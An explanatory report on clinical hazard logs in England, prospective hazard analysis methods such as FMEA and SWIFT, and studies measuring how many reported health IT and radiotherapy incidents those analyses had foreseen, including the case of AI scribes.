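# Do hazard logs anticipate the failures that open-ended AI systems produce?

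## What is a hazard log, and when has it foreseen a failure?

A hazard log lists the ways a system could harm people, with the causes of each, an estimate of the risk and the measures against it. A team writes the log before the system goes into use and revises it for as long as the system runs. High-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long worked this way. The National Health Service (NHS) in England adopted the practice for its software in 2009. Thousands of clinicians have since trained and taken up posts as the clinical safety officers responsible for this work, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

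Every entry in a hazard log is in effect a forecast that a certain harm could occur. Once the system is in use, researchers can compare these forecasts with the harms that did occur. Health care is a good place to try this because health care organizations keep hazard logs and publish analyses of what went wrong. The comparison matters more now that hospitals use language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model might write, so it is unclear whether a hazard log can cover the harms that might result.

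In the English standards a hazard is "a potential source of harm to a patient", such as a patient receiving more of a drug than the doctor intended. A cause is anything that could lead to the hazard, such as a misplaced decimal point or a menu that opens on the wrong strength. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, not how often the fault occurs. A wrong dose may appear in a record every week but injure someone only once in ten years, because pharmacists catch the rest. Risk combines severity and likelihood. A control is a measure meant to prevent the hazard or limit its harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. An incident is an event in use that harmed someone or could have, including near misses, which someone caught in time.

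### The order of work in England

Two standards govern the work. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and other care organisations that use it. The current versions date from 2018. Public bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance, but NHS England notes that recent changes in the law would let future versions bind care organisations and IT suppliers. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because AI brings risks that the current texts do not adequately address. The directory entry for NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* standard gives the consultation's closing date as 11 September 2026.

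*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) explains that the steps follow the international standard for medical devices. The team first defines what the system does and in what care setting. It then lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and compares that risk with a threshold fixed beforehand. Where the risk is too high, the team chooses controls, puts them in place and checks that they work. If a risk stays too high and no further control is practicable, the team has to show that the clinical benefit outweighs it or reconsider the project. After launch, staff monitor whether the controls still work and look for hazards that the first analysis missed, so the process already allows for an incomplete list.

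This process produces a hazard log, which holds the evidence, and a clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument from that evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. A clinical safety officer oversees both. For the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published NHS log for a data-exchange standard, the officer must approve every new version. Habli, White and colleagues found in *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (2017) that care organisations commonly adapt the manufacturer's log to their own setting.

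NHS Digital & PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018) concerns a standard set of headings for children's health records. Five people, including a general practitioner, a paediatrician and a safety engineer, met online for three hours to review seven hazards from an earlier assessment. They agreed that the seven were "bounding", which presumably means that nothing important lay outside them, but the report gives no test of that claim.

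For the scoring they used a matrix that the *UK Core Hazard Log* also contains:

| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 5 is unacceptable, and a 4 obliges the team to remove the hazard or add controls. A 3 is tolerable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing it would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. Five of the seven hazards scored above 2 at first. One of them, "Incorrect patient identified and given treatment", started at 4, and controls that relied on each patient's unique NHS number brought it down to 3. The team left it at 3, with a written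 justification that nothing could make the consequences less severe and that the likelihood was already as low as they could get it.

### Searching for hazards

This scoring doesn't help with a hazard that nobody thought of, so a hazard log depends on how well people search for hazards. Safety engineers have developed several structured ways to search, known together as prospective hazard analysis.

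Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to health care from aerospace and car making. A team from several professions maps a process as a flowchart and asks at each step what could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) includes examples from an FMEA of lung radiotherapy. Failing to take the images that check the patient's position scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while a late treatment plan scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The multiplication is questionable because the scores are ranks, not quantities. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of two failures that both come to 192, one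 scored 3 × 8 × 8 and the other 8 × 3 × 8. If the severity of each rises by one point, the first comes to 256 and the second to 216.

The United States Veterans Administration designed HFMEA, the health care version, in 2001. It keeps the flowchart and the step-by-step questions but shortens the scales to four points. The team then uses a decision tree to pick out the failures that deserve further work, and considers detectability only for those. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran a slightly modified HFMEA in a London service where pharmacists manage patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Five members of staff spent six hours, including lunch, analysing a process with seven main steps. They rated each failure green, yellow, amber or red, and put the amber and red ones through the decision tree.

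The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker, and a different group of five used it to assess the same warfarin service in two hours. For each step, the facilitators asked what would happen if it went wrong, with questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The group then worked out the effects and ranked the resulting risks. SWIFT takes less time partly because it stops there, while HFMEA goes on to causes and remedies. Habli and colleagues report that the most common technique in England appears to be what-if questions combined with stories about how people use the software. Another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), covers unsafe control actions and interactions as well as failed parts.

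### Open-ended systems

FMEA, HFMEA and SWIFT all need a description of what is being analysed, and conventional software has one. An electronic prescribing system, for example, has a known set of screens, fields and rules, and its specification defines what should happen to a number entered in the dose field. Because the software has a finite number of intended functions, a team can go through them one by one and ask how each might fail, although users may still act in ways the team didn't expect.

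An open-ended system is one whose inputs, outputs and uses are too varied to list or specify in full. Examples are language models and AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Conventional software can be open-ended too, since prescribing systems have free-text boxes and local settings, but to a much smaller degree. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that products built on language models "may introduce new functions unintentionally". A doctor who types an instruction about the style of a note might get back a recommended next step, or comments on the doctor's own performance, without meaning to ask for either. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where a patient talked about cancer treatment and the draft note included advice to continue chemotherapy. No specification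 for a cardiology note-taker would have included oncology advice as a function to analyse.

### A worked entry: the AI scribe

The tool in that clinic was an AI scribe. Such a product records a consultation, turns the speech into a transcript and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a clinical note. The clinician checks the note before it goes into the patient's record. Some scribes also draw on information already in the record. Suppose a general practice wants to introduce one. Its hazard log would have many entries, and one of them, invented here, might look like this:

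| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note states the wrong dose |
| Possible harm | A later prescriber relies on the note, and the patient takes too much or too little |
| Cause A | The speech recognition mishears the dose, for example "fifty" for "fifteen" |
| Cause B | The transcript is right, but the model attaches one drug's dose to another drug when it summarises |
| Control 1 | The clinician reads and approves the note before it enters the record |
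| Control 2 | The software compares each dose with the medication list in the record and flags any difference |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Residual risk | Major severity, low likelihood: 3 |

There is evidence for this hazard. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on simulated medication histories in which a scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Eight of the errors concerned a drug's strength or form and two the dosing directions; in one case the scribe recorded 145 mg as 160 mg. Errors similar to cause A have occurred in a cardiology clinic, where a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". For cause B, the commentary *Beyond human ears* describes scribes misreading the context of a remark and so recording the wrong medication. Control 1 is standard. In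 a July 2026 letter to NHS organisations, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England holds users responsible for reviewing whatever the scribe generates before anyone relies on it. Control 2 is a design feature and works only if the scribe is connected to the patient record, which NHS England also asks for.

The hazard scores 3 because an overdose could kill one patient, which the matrix classes as major, and the likelihood is "medium", meaning possible. The two controls should lower the likelihood to "low", meaning that harm could occur but in the great majority of cases will not, but the matrix still gives a 3. To reach 2, the practice would have to argue that the chance of harm was negligible, which is hard to defend for a tool that drafts notes all day. It must therefore add another control or explain in writing why it cannot, as the children's record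 standard did. Someone on the team could just as reasonably object that a software fault would repeat across many patients. Several deaths count as catastrophic, which would raise the score to 4 and make further action mandatory.

### What counts as foresight

Coverage is the share of real incidents that match an entry in the log or analysis. If 18 of 30 incidents match, coverage is 60 per cent. The figure depends heavily on which of three kinds of match the person counting accepts. An incident matches by harm if the log listed the harm that occurred. It matches by cause if the log also listed how that harm came about. It matches by control if the log included a control that would have stopped the event or limited the damage had it worked as described.

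In an invented incident with the scribe, a hospital has cut a woman's dose of the heart drug bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, but the medication list at her general practice still says 5 mg. At her next appointment the doctor tells her to carry on with the bisoprolol, and neither of them mentions a dose. The scribe takes the missing dose from the record and writes "5 mg". The software compares this with the medication list and finds no difference. The doctor has heard no other figure and approves the note. A pharmacist notices the error some days later, before the woman has taken a wrong tablet.

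The incident matches the log by harm, since the note stated the wrong dose. It does not match by cause, because the scribe did not mishear anything or confuse two drugs. It also does not match by control, because the medication list used to check the note was itself wrong, and the doctor could not have spotted the error by reading. If the woman's husband, sitting beside her, had instead mentioned his own 10 mg dose of the same drug and the scribe had put that figure in her note, the incident would have matched by both harm and control. The log does not list this cause either, but the comparison with the medication list would have flagged the error.

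A match by harm is easy to make, since anyone can predict that a tool that records doses will sometimes record a wrong one, but it gives a designer very little idea of what to change. A match by cause identifies a point where someone could have intervened. A match by control is useful even when nobody foresaw the cause, because the control still protects the patient.

### Why incidents are an imperfect test

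Low coverage can mean either poor foresight or good prevention, because a hazard that a team listed and controlled well produces no incidents to count. Suppose a system can fail in 100 ways, each of which would cause one incident a year if left alone. The log lists 80 of them, and its controls prevent nine in ten of the incidents they address. Over a year the listed hazards cause 8 incidents and the unlisted ones 20. Coverage is therefore 8 out of 28, or 29 per cent, even though the team had foreseen 80 per cent of the failures. If the controls had no effect, coverage would be 80 per cent.

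The record of incidents is also very incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up only about 6 per cent of the adverse events that a systematic review of patient records found. Spontaneous reports captured about 1 per cent of prescribing errors. The missing cases probably differ from the reported ones, because staff report only what they notice and recognise as a failure. A wrong dose that goes unnoticed in a scribe's note, for example, appears in no incident database. The failures that staff recognise are also the ones that come to mind in a hazard workshop, so checking a log against incident reports would make it look more complete than it is.

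Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a log anticipated a failure. A log with the single line "the patient comes to harm" would match every harmful incident ever reported. Real logs are more specific than that, but Habli and colleagues found entries as generic as "wrong prescription", with little clinical context, and others, such as "network unavailability", that describe a technical fault but leave out the harm. Potts and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing the hazards from their HFMEA and SWIFT workshops. The HFMEA group had written "Failure to document", while the SWIFT group had named particular things that staff might fail to record, and the researchers decided to count the broad entry as a partial match. Two of them, judging independently, reached a kappa of 0.48 at the first attempt. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and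 1 is perfect, so this was moderate agreement, even though both knew the service well. Anyone matching an incident to a log also already knows what happened, and can easily read it into a loosely worded entry.

The date of an entry also matters because logs change, as they should. In a radiotherapy study, *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, staff used incoming reports to add 16 failure modes that the original analysis had missed. If those reports were compared with the updated list, they would all seem to have been foreseen. A fair test needs the log as it stood before the incident, and a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the date of that log and the kind of match its authors accepted.

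## What has gone wrong with health IT in practice?

Testing a hazard log requires a record of what went wrong. One of the fullest comes from England's national programme for IT, a government scheme of the 2000s to bring electronic records and other digital systems into the NHS. A dedicated safety team handled 850 events between September 2005 and November 2011, and researchers later analysed them all. In 574 events (68 per cent), someone had noticed circumstances that could lead to harm. Another 205 had a visible effect on care, and 36 were near misses. Only 22 (3 per cent) involved harm to patients, including three deaths.

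The 850 events had 1,606 contributing problems, 92 per cent of which the researchers judged to be mainly technical. The rest mainly concerned human factors, such as wrong entries or poor training. The odds of being involved in harm were about four times as high for human problems as for technical ones. This estimate is rough because so few events were harmful (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3). Even so, a team that allocated space in its hazard log by how often each kind of problem occurred would probably neglect some of the problems that injure people.

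Software can also spread a fault widely. Of the 850 events, 191 (23 per cent) affected at least ten people or more than one IT system. Of these large events, 39 per cent disrupted care, compared with 20 per cent of the smaller ones. According to the review *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology*, IT differs from most other risks to patients because one problem can harm many people in a single event.

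### Sorting the problems

The researchers sorted these events with a scheme that Magrabi and colleagues had built from Australian reports. Of 42,616 incidents that staff in one Australian state reported from 2003 to 2005, only 99, about 0.2 per cent, concerned computers. Magrabi's group later added software problems from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, then tried the scheme on the English events and on 90 incidents from Australian general practice. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Classification tool for health service organisations* (2020) sets out the resulting scheme and says that a systematic review of 34 studies supported it. The International Organization for Standardization used the scheme in 2019 as the basis for a specification on reporting.

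The scheme has 24 categories in four groups. The availability and infrastructure group covers power cuts, slow networks, viruses and expired licences. The group on how people use the system includes wrong entries, gaps in training, interruptions and unauthorised access. The group on the system itself includes wrong output, awkward screens, poor local settings and faulty connections to other software or to devices such as infusion pumps. The last group, transitions, covers software updates, moving old records into a new system, working partly on paper, and switching to paper when the system is down.

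The scheme is more useful as a checklist of places to look for hazards than as a hazard log with one line for each category. Such a log would look thorough, but an entry like "problems with a software update" is too vague for anyone to know what to test.

### Why the studies disagree about harm

In the national programme, 3 per cent of events involved harm. Other studies give much higher figures, largely because they draw on different kinds of report. *The effects and preventability of 2627 patient safety incidents* (2019) searched ten years of incident reports from England and Wales for the words "computer", "system", "workstation" and "network". It found 2,627 IT failures and could assess harm in 2,557 of them. Of these, 82 per cent caused no harm, 13 per cent low harm and 4 per cent moderate harm. Fourteen caused severe harm and four contributed to a patient's death. In total, about 18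 per cent involved some harm, six times the share in the national programme. The programme's safety team recorded many dangers that had not yet affected a patient, whereas hospital staff presumably file incident reports mostly when something has happened.

Malpractice claims lie at the other extreme. *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* (Graber, Siegal and colleagues, 2019) examined 248 cases from a large American claims database, fewer than 1 per cent of those coded in 2012 and 2013. More than 80 per cent involved moderate or severe harm, as expected, since few people sue over a near miss. The paper also concluded that the likelihood of harm depended more on the patient's situation than on the class of error. This is hard to capture in a hazard log, where a team usually gives each hazard a single severity score, even though the same double dose may leave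 one patient unaffected and kill another.

Two reviewers judged 75 per cent of the 2,627 failures in England and Wales to be preventable. This figure does not measure how many of them a hazard log could have predicted. The reviewers already knew how each incident had turned out, and a fault that is easy to prevent once someone knows about it may have been hard to foresee.

### Technical faults and human error

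Researchers disagree just as much about how far the technology is to blame. The technical share was 92 per cent in the national programme and 55 per cent in the early Australian reports. In Sweden, *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports* (Jabin, Pan and Nilsson, 2024) attributed 36 per cent of 120 problems to technical factors and 64 per cent to human ones, though its 90 incidents came from just 15 informants. A larger Finnish study of 2,379 incidents from more than 20 hospitals found that 73 per cent concerned the interaction between people and computers, as cited in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026).

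Part of the explanation is probably who receives the reports. The English events went to an IT safety team, and people tend to send such a team technical faults. The studies also separate human from technical problems differently. Jabin and colleagues counted a doctor's prescription of the wrong drug as a human problem, and a medication list that looked different to doctors and to pharmacists as a technical one. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) objects to such labels more broadly. It argues that when a report blames a user's slip, a closer look often reveals a default setting, a confusing screen or time pressure that made the slip likely.

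Ranum's *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* describes a malpractice insurer's case in which a physician meant to order 15 mg of morphine every eight hours. The drop-down menu offered 15 mg and 200 mg, and the physician picked 200 mg. The patient took one dose along with the sedative Xanax and spent a night in hospital. This error fits two categories in Magrabi's scheme, wrong entry and poorly arranged menus. The choice of category matters in a hazard log because the recorded cause influences which control the team chooses. The team will probably think of training if it writes "prescriber selects the wrong strength", but it can change the menu if it writes "the menu puts 200 mg next to 15 mg".

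### Failures that recur

Some of the most detailed accounts come from the US Veterans Health Administration. Meeks, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns*, studied 100 completed investigations from 55 of its facilities. Specialists had spent about 30 days on each, reading system logs and trying to reproduce the fault with test patients, so the causes are better established than in ordinary incident reports. Seventy-four investigations concerned unsafe technology and 25 unsafe use of it, but 70 involved more than one aspect of the work, such as both the software and the workflow around it. Four kinds of failure accounted for 94 of the 100.

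In 36 cases the display did not suit the task. A pharmacist approving an unusually large order for a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose fluid, entered the wrong amount. The system gave a warning, but users had learned to distrust its warnings because so many were false alarms. Someone overrode this one, and a nurse gave the excessive dose. Physicians in Switzerland described similar problems to Schwappach and colleagues. One overlooked a prescription from 6.50 a.m. because the medication screen started at 7 a.m. The physician prescribed the drug again, and the patient received an overdose. Of the 385 Swiss accounts that the researchers could classify, 22 per cent concerned usability and design, and 25 per cent concerned ordering, alerts and checks. Another 17 per cent involved the wrong patient's record, often because a previous patient's window was still open.

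Changes to software or its settings led to 24 of the American cases. During one update, someone accidentally changed a configuration file, which disconnected the record system from the printers that label laboratory specimens. The staff did not recognise the fault at once because they had arrived after the printers were set up.

England has had similar trouble with local settings. In November 2025 HSSIB, the national patient safety investigator, reviewed 112 investigations by itself and its predecessor, 63 of which had findings about electronic record systems. Some organisations had created risks they did not recognise when they configured a system locally. In one case a hospital extended its prescribing software from adult wards to the children's department. A four-year-old girl needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. The prescriber chose an adult strength from a "quick list",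 and the software filled in a dose that the prescriber had to replace by hand. The order went through at 15,000 units. She received five doses over three days, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

Another 17 American cases involved a connection between systems. In one, a patient allergic to ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, came to an emergency department with raised blood pressure. The allergy was on record at another site, but a network problem prevented staff from checking that record. The patient received the drug and needed treatment for the reaction. Such failures are more common in some settings than in others. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality*, a systematic review, cites one study that attributed 18.1 per cent of 557 record-related events to problems of this kind and another that attributed 7.9 per cent of 2,625.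 In the larger study, these problems arose more often between systems inside one facility than in exchanges with outside providers.

The last 17 cases are the most troubling for anyone writing a hazard log. They involve what Meeks and colleagues call hidden dependencies, where one part of the system affects another in ways its users don't know about. In one hospital, staff temporarily placed an admitted patient in an outpatient unit. When the patient moved to a ward, the software removed some medicines from the active list because doctors had ordered them under outpatient status. Nobody expected to have to order them again. In another case, a blood bank received a bulk order that overwhelmed the algorithm for matching blood products. The delay stopped staff from entering any more blood orders. Until then, no one knew that all blood orders depended on that algorithm.

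Outages and crashes also recur. One Swiss physician reported that the blood-ordering system failed in an emergency and the patient had to receive O-negative blood instead of a fully compatible transfusion. Another described operations delayed by up to 90 minutes. HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems risk from loss of functionality* covers this problem and gives upgrades and cyberattacks as examples of causes.

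Some failures go unnoticed while they are happening. At one English hospital, discharge summaries from one unit had been going unsent for about a year when a general practitioner contacted the hospital. The unit's sign-off process differed from the one on other wards, and its staff were unclear about it. The hospital found several near misses and one incident involving harm.

### What a log would have needed

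The table covers five of these cases. For each, it gives two invented log entries, one that would have matched the case by harm and one that would have matched it by cause.

| What happened | Entry that matches by harm | Entry that matches by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Girl receives nearly ten times her dose of a blood thinner | A child receives an overdose | The quick list offers adult strengths and fills in a dose that the prescriber must replace |
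| Patient receives a drug despite a recorded allergy | A patient receives a drug they are allergic to | A network fault blocks the check of allergies recorded at other sites |
| Medicines disappear after a move to a ward | A patient misses needed medicines | The software cancels outpatient orders when the patient moves to a ward |
| Blood products arrive late | Treatment is delayed | A bulk order overloads the matching algorithm and holds up all other orders |
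| Discharge summaries stay unsent for a year | The general practitioner lacks information about hospital care | One unit signs off summaries by a different process that its staff find unclear |

A team could write entries like those in the middle column without seeing the software, yet those entries would match a large share of the incidents in all the studies above if compared by harm.

The entries in the right-hand column require local knowledge, some of which was obtainable. A children's doctor who had tried to prescribe a blood thinner on the new system before launch could have noticed the adult strengths. Comparing the discharge process on each ward would have shown that one unit discharged patients differently. The blood bank's problem was harder to anticipate, because someone would have had to know both how the algorithm behaved under load and that a bulk order of that kind might arrive.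 The manufacturer is more likely to know about the algorithm, and the hospital is more likely to know about the orders.

Even a thorough search afterwards does not always establish the cause of an incident. Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, classified 427 reports from a Finnish university hospital that was replacing its record system. Eighty-nine of them, about a fifth, clearly stemmed from the part of the system that handles medication, but the researchers could not find a specific root cause. A hazard log may list the harm described in such a report, but nobody can tell whether it also lists the cause.

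In *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (2026), Jabin argues that many of the most significant IT risks become apparent only in routine use, and that prospective methods struggle to find them. The cases above fit that view but can't establish it, because incident reports describe failures that surfaced in use, whether or not someone had recorded them beforehand, and none of these studies compared the incidents with a hazard log. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly for clinical processes.

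### Do fixed categories still fit?

To match incidents with log entries, researchers need to describe both in comparable terms, and there is now some doubt that fixed categories allow this. The Finnish researchers began with eight main categories from earlier work and ended with 13. They had to separate workflow problems from usability problems and add subcategories for data that went astray while old and new systems ran side by side. Unplanned downtime, which earlier studies had recorded, did not appear in their reports. They concluded that the types of error change as record systems develop. A log built from an older system's incidents would therefore be partly out of date when a new system was introduced.

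In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, Jabin (2026) argues that better categories will not solve the problem. His example is a medication order that a physician enters twice because of the screen design and the way the work is organised. Different schemes would file it as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a design fault, and each label omits the interaction that produced it. Labels also hide how a problem developed, since the record usually starts when someone noticed it. If the same fault occurs on several wards, the database shows separate incidents. A category such as "use error" also encourages people to blame the user.

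Jabin's argument rests on one simplified example, without new data, and he wants to keep classification for surveillance. Researchers can apply categories consistently, with 97.7 per cent agreement in the Finnish study and a kappa of 0.86 in the study by Schwappach and colleagues. These figures don't refute his objection, because two people can agree on a label that leaves out the cause.

Repeated faults affect coverage, the share of reports that match the hazard log. Suppose a system has ten distinct faults and the log lists five of them. If each fault produces one report, coverage is 50 per cent. If one of the unlisted faults occurs on 11 wards and produces 11 reports, only 5 of 20 reports match and coverage drops to 25 per cent. If the repeated fault is a listed one instead, coverage is 75 per cent. The team anticipated five of the ten faults in all three cases, so anyone reporting coverage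 for health IT should say whether they counted reports or distinct faults.

### What voluntary reports leave out

None of these datasets gives a rate of failure, because nobody counted how often the systems worked as intended. Counts alone can be misleading. At the Finnish hospital, reports related to the record system rose from 82 in the six months before the change to 501 in the six months after. The new system may well have caused more incidents, but reports about everything else fell from 493 to 410 over the same period, which suggests that staff were also paying more attention to the record system or blaming it more readily. Palojoki and colleagues treat the increase as only indicative.

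Surveys give some idea of what goes unreported. In December 2024 Schwappach and colleagues asked Swiss physicians whether the record system had put a patient at risk in the past four weeks, and 398 (23.9 per cent) said yes. About half of them had not reported the incident through any formal channel, and 17.6 per cent had told no one. Only 1,933 of the 20,245 physicians invited completed the survey, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond, so the 23.9 per cent could be too high for physicians in general. The survey is better evidence that many incidents physicians notice never reach a database.

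Even a reported incident may not be counted as an IT incident. Schwappach and colleagues point out that staff who give a wrong dose because of a confusing screen will probably report a medication error. A search for "computer" or "system" will then miss the report unless it contains one of those words. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) adds that incident forms in most jurisdictions have no core field for which record system was in use. The 0.2 per cent in the early Australian data is therefore best read as a minimum. Some contracts between software vendors and health care providers also stop clinicians from sharing details such as screenshots, which makes it harder for one hospital to learn from another's incidents.

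Other reports contain too little information to use. The Finnish researchers set aside 74 of their 501 reports for this reason, and the Swiss group could not classify 24 of 409, one of which read only "medication administration error". A Swedish national database is more helpful because it includes the manufacturer's conclusion alongside the description of each event. *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports* analyses reports from this database, although there were few of them.

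Surveys, like reports, miss failures that nobody has noticed, such as the discharge summaries that nobody knew were unsent until the general practitioner called. One way round this is to test systems directly. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,657 yearly results from a standard safety test of electronic ordering and record systems in American hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9 per cent in 2009 to 65.6 per cent in 2018, so hospitals were still failing about a third of the test. Such a test can reveal faults that staff have never noticed, but, like a hazard log, it can include only problems that somebody has thought of.

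## How many real incidents had hazard analyses foreseen?

A few research groups have measured how much a hazard list misses by comparing it with the incidents that staff reported from the same service. They all used FMEA, which lists the possible failures, or failure modes, at each step of a process. Three of the studies give a simple count of matches, and a fourth collected its incident reports after the list was complete.

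### Three hospital comparisons

In 2009, two teams from two teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues then searched the trust's database for incidents involving either drug between January 2006 and January 2009. They found 52 and kept 22, excluding, among others, those involving children or patients on dialysis. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22. Seven of the nine incidents they had not anticipated were omitted doses, and in the other two the prescriber had written the wrong route on the drug chart.

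Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other failure, but neither team had listed them. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and spent two days in the laboratories arrived at the same main steps as the teams, so they had not misunderstood the process. The researchers showed the results to 56 colleagues who had been invited to the meetings but had not taken part. Only three replied, but one pointed out that the teams had also left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

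In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) studied the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims high doses of radiation at a small target. Their team of oncologists, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff listed 63 failure modes. The department's reporting system held 33 near misses related to this kind of planning, and the team had anticipated 20 of them.

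The third study, Gilmore and Rowbottom's *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, comes from an English cancer centre. One of the two drafted 34 failure modes for lung radiotherapy from old risk assessments and his own knowledge of the work. A team of seven scored them, removed two and added four. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. Between April 2017 and March 2019, the centre gave lung radiotherapy to 750 patients, and staff reported 38 incidents, of which 25 matched the list. The other 13 were six delays, three problems with appointment times, two failures to take a weekly image, one failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and one software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable.

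| Study | Process | Incidents | Matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | Radiotherapy planning | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Plain sum | | 93 | 58 | 62% |

The last row is a simple sum, not a pooled estimate, because the studies covered different processes, used lists of different detail, and each group of researchers decided for itself what counted as a match. The samples are also small. By a standard formula for proportions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 39 to 77 per cent for the antibiotics and 50 to 79 per cent for lung radiotherapy. These intervals account for chance, but not for under-reporting or for researchers matching incidents to the list too generously.

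### What the percentage is a percentage of

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that FMEA missed 17 per cent of failures, which looks much better than the result in the table because they used a different denominator. They added the 13 unforeseen near misses to the 63 listed failure modes, and 13 is 17 per cent of the resulting 76 possible failures. The same 13 are 39 per cent of the 33 near misses that staff reported.

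The 17 per cent is a poor measure of foresight because a team can lower it just by listing more failures. If the team had listed another 40 failures, none of which ever happened, the share missed would have fallen from 17 to 11 per cent without the list covering any more of the near misses. The larger total is useful for measuring what the reports left out. Of the 76 failures, 43, or 57 per cent, were on the list but not in the reports, so a department that relied on reports alone would never have considered them. Existing controls may prevent some of those 43, and others may never happen.

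The scope of the comparison matters just as much. One kind of failure accounts for most of the misses in each study, and a researcher who ruled it out of scope would have reported much higher coverage from the same list. Without its nine delays and appointment problems, the lung study would have covered 25 out of 29 failures, or 86 per cent. Without the omitted doses, the antibiotic study would have covered 13 out of 15, or 87 per cent.

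*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (Kapur, Goode and colleagues, 2013) describes a New York radiotherapy department whose staff had filed more than 2,600 reports since 2007. Delays to treatment or its planning made up 46 per cent of the effects on patients that they recorded. A hazard list that left out delays could therefore have matched at most 54 per cent of those reports. Whether that would be a serious fault depends on the patient. A day's wait for an appointment is a nuisance to most people, but a long delay can allow a tumour to grow.

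### How close the matches were

None of the three studies separates matches by harm from matches by cause. The researchers matched incidents with failure modes, which can be broad or narrow. Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge that their 36 entries were fairly coarse. For example, a single entry covers a planner producing a plan that the treatment machine cannot deliver, although many different mistakes could cause this. Three reported incidents matched that entry.

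The software fault in the same study also produced an undeliverable plan, but the researchers counted it as a miss because the entry listed only human error and unrealistic requests from oncologists as causes. Matching on outcome alone would have raised the count from 25 to 26 of the 38 incidents. The difference is small, but every broad entry requires a similar choice, and readers cannot tell from the totals how the researchers made it.

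The one piece of evidence on controls comes from the 38 lung incidents. The expected check caught the problem in 36 of them. In the other two, a radiographer checking the plan overlooked wrong information about how to hold the patient still, and staff noticed it only from the images they took at the first treatment session. An error that got past every check would probably not have been reported, so the figure is weak evidence of how many errors escaped.

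Hardly any of the incidents did serious harm. Those in the antibiotic study were rated as causing minor harm or none, the lung incidents harmed nobody, and the planning study dealt only with near misses. The coverage figures therefore show how well the lists covered everyday problems, but not whether they would have included a rare fatal one.

### Prediction or memory

In none of these three comparisons was the hazard list clearly written before the incidents happened. In the antibiotic study, the incidents ran until January 2009 and the teams met during that year. Yang and colleagues compared their list with reports they call historical, from a system that had been running for two and a half years. Gilmore and Rowbottom give no date for their analysis, but the service already existed and the first draft drew on earlier risk assessments.

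In such studies a match may mean only that someone on the team remembered the incident or a similar one, so the 62 per cent is weaker evidence of foresight. This also makes the misses look worse. People left omitted doses off their lists even though they worked in hospitals where patients kept missing doses of antibiotics. They could have recalled this common problem or looked it up in the trust's own database.

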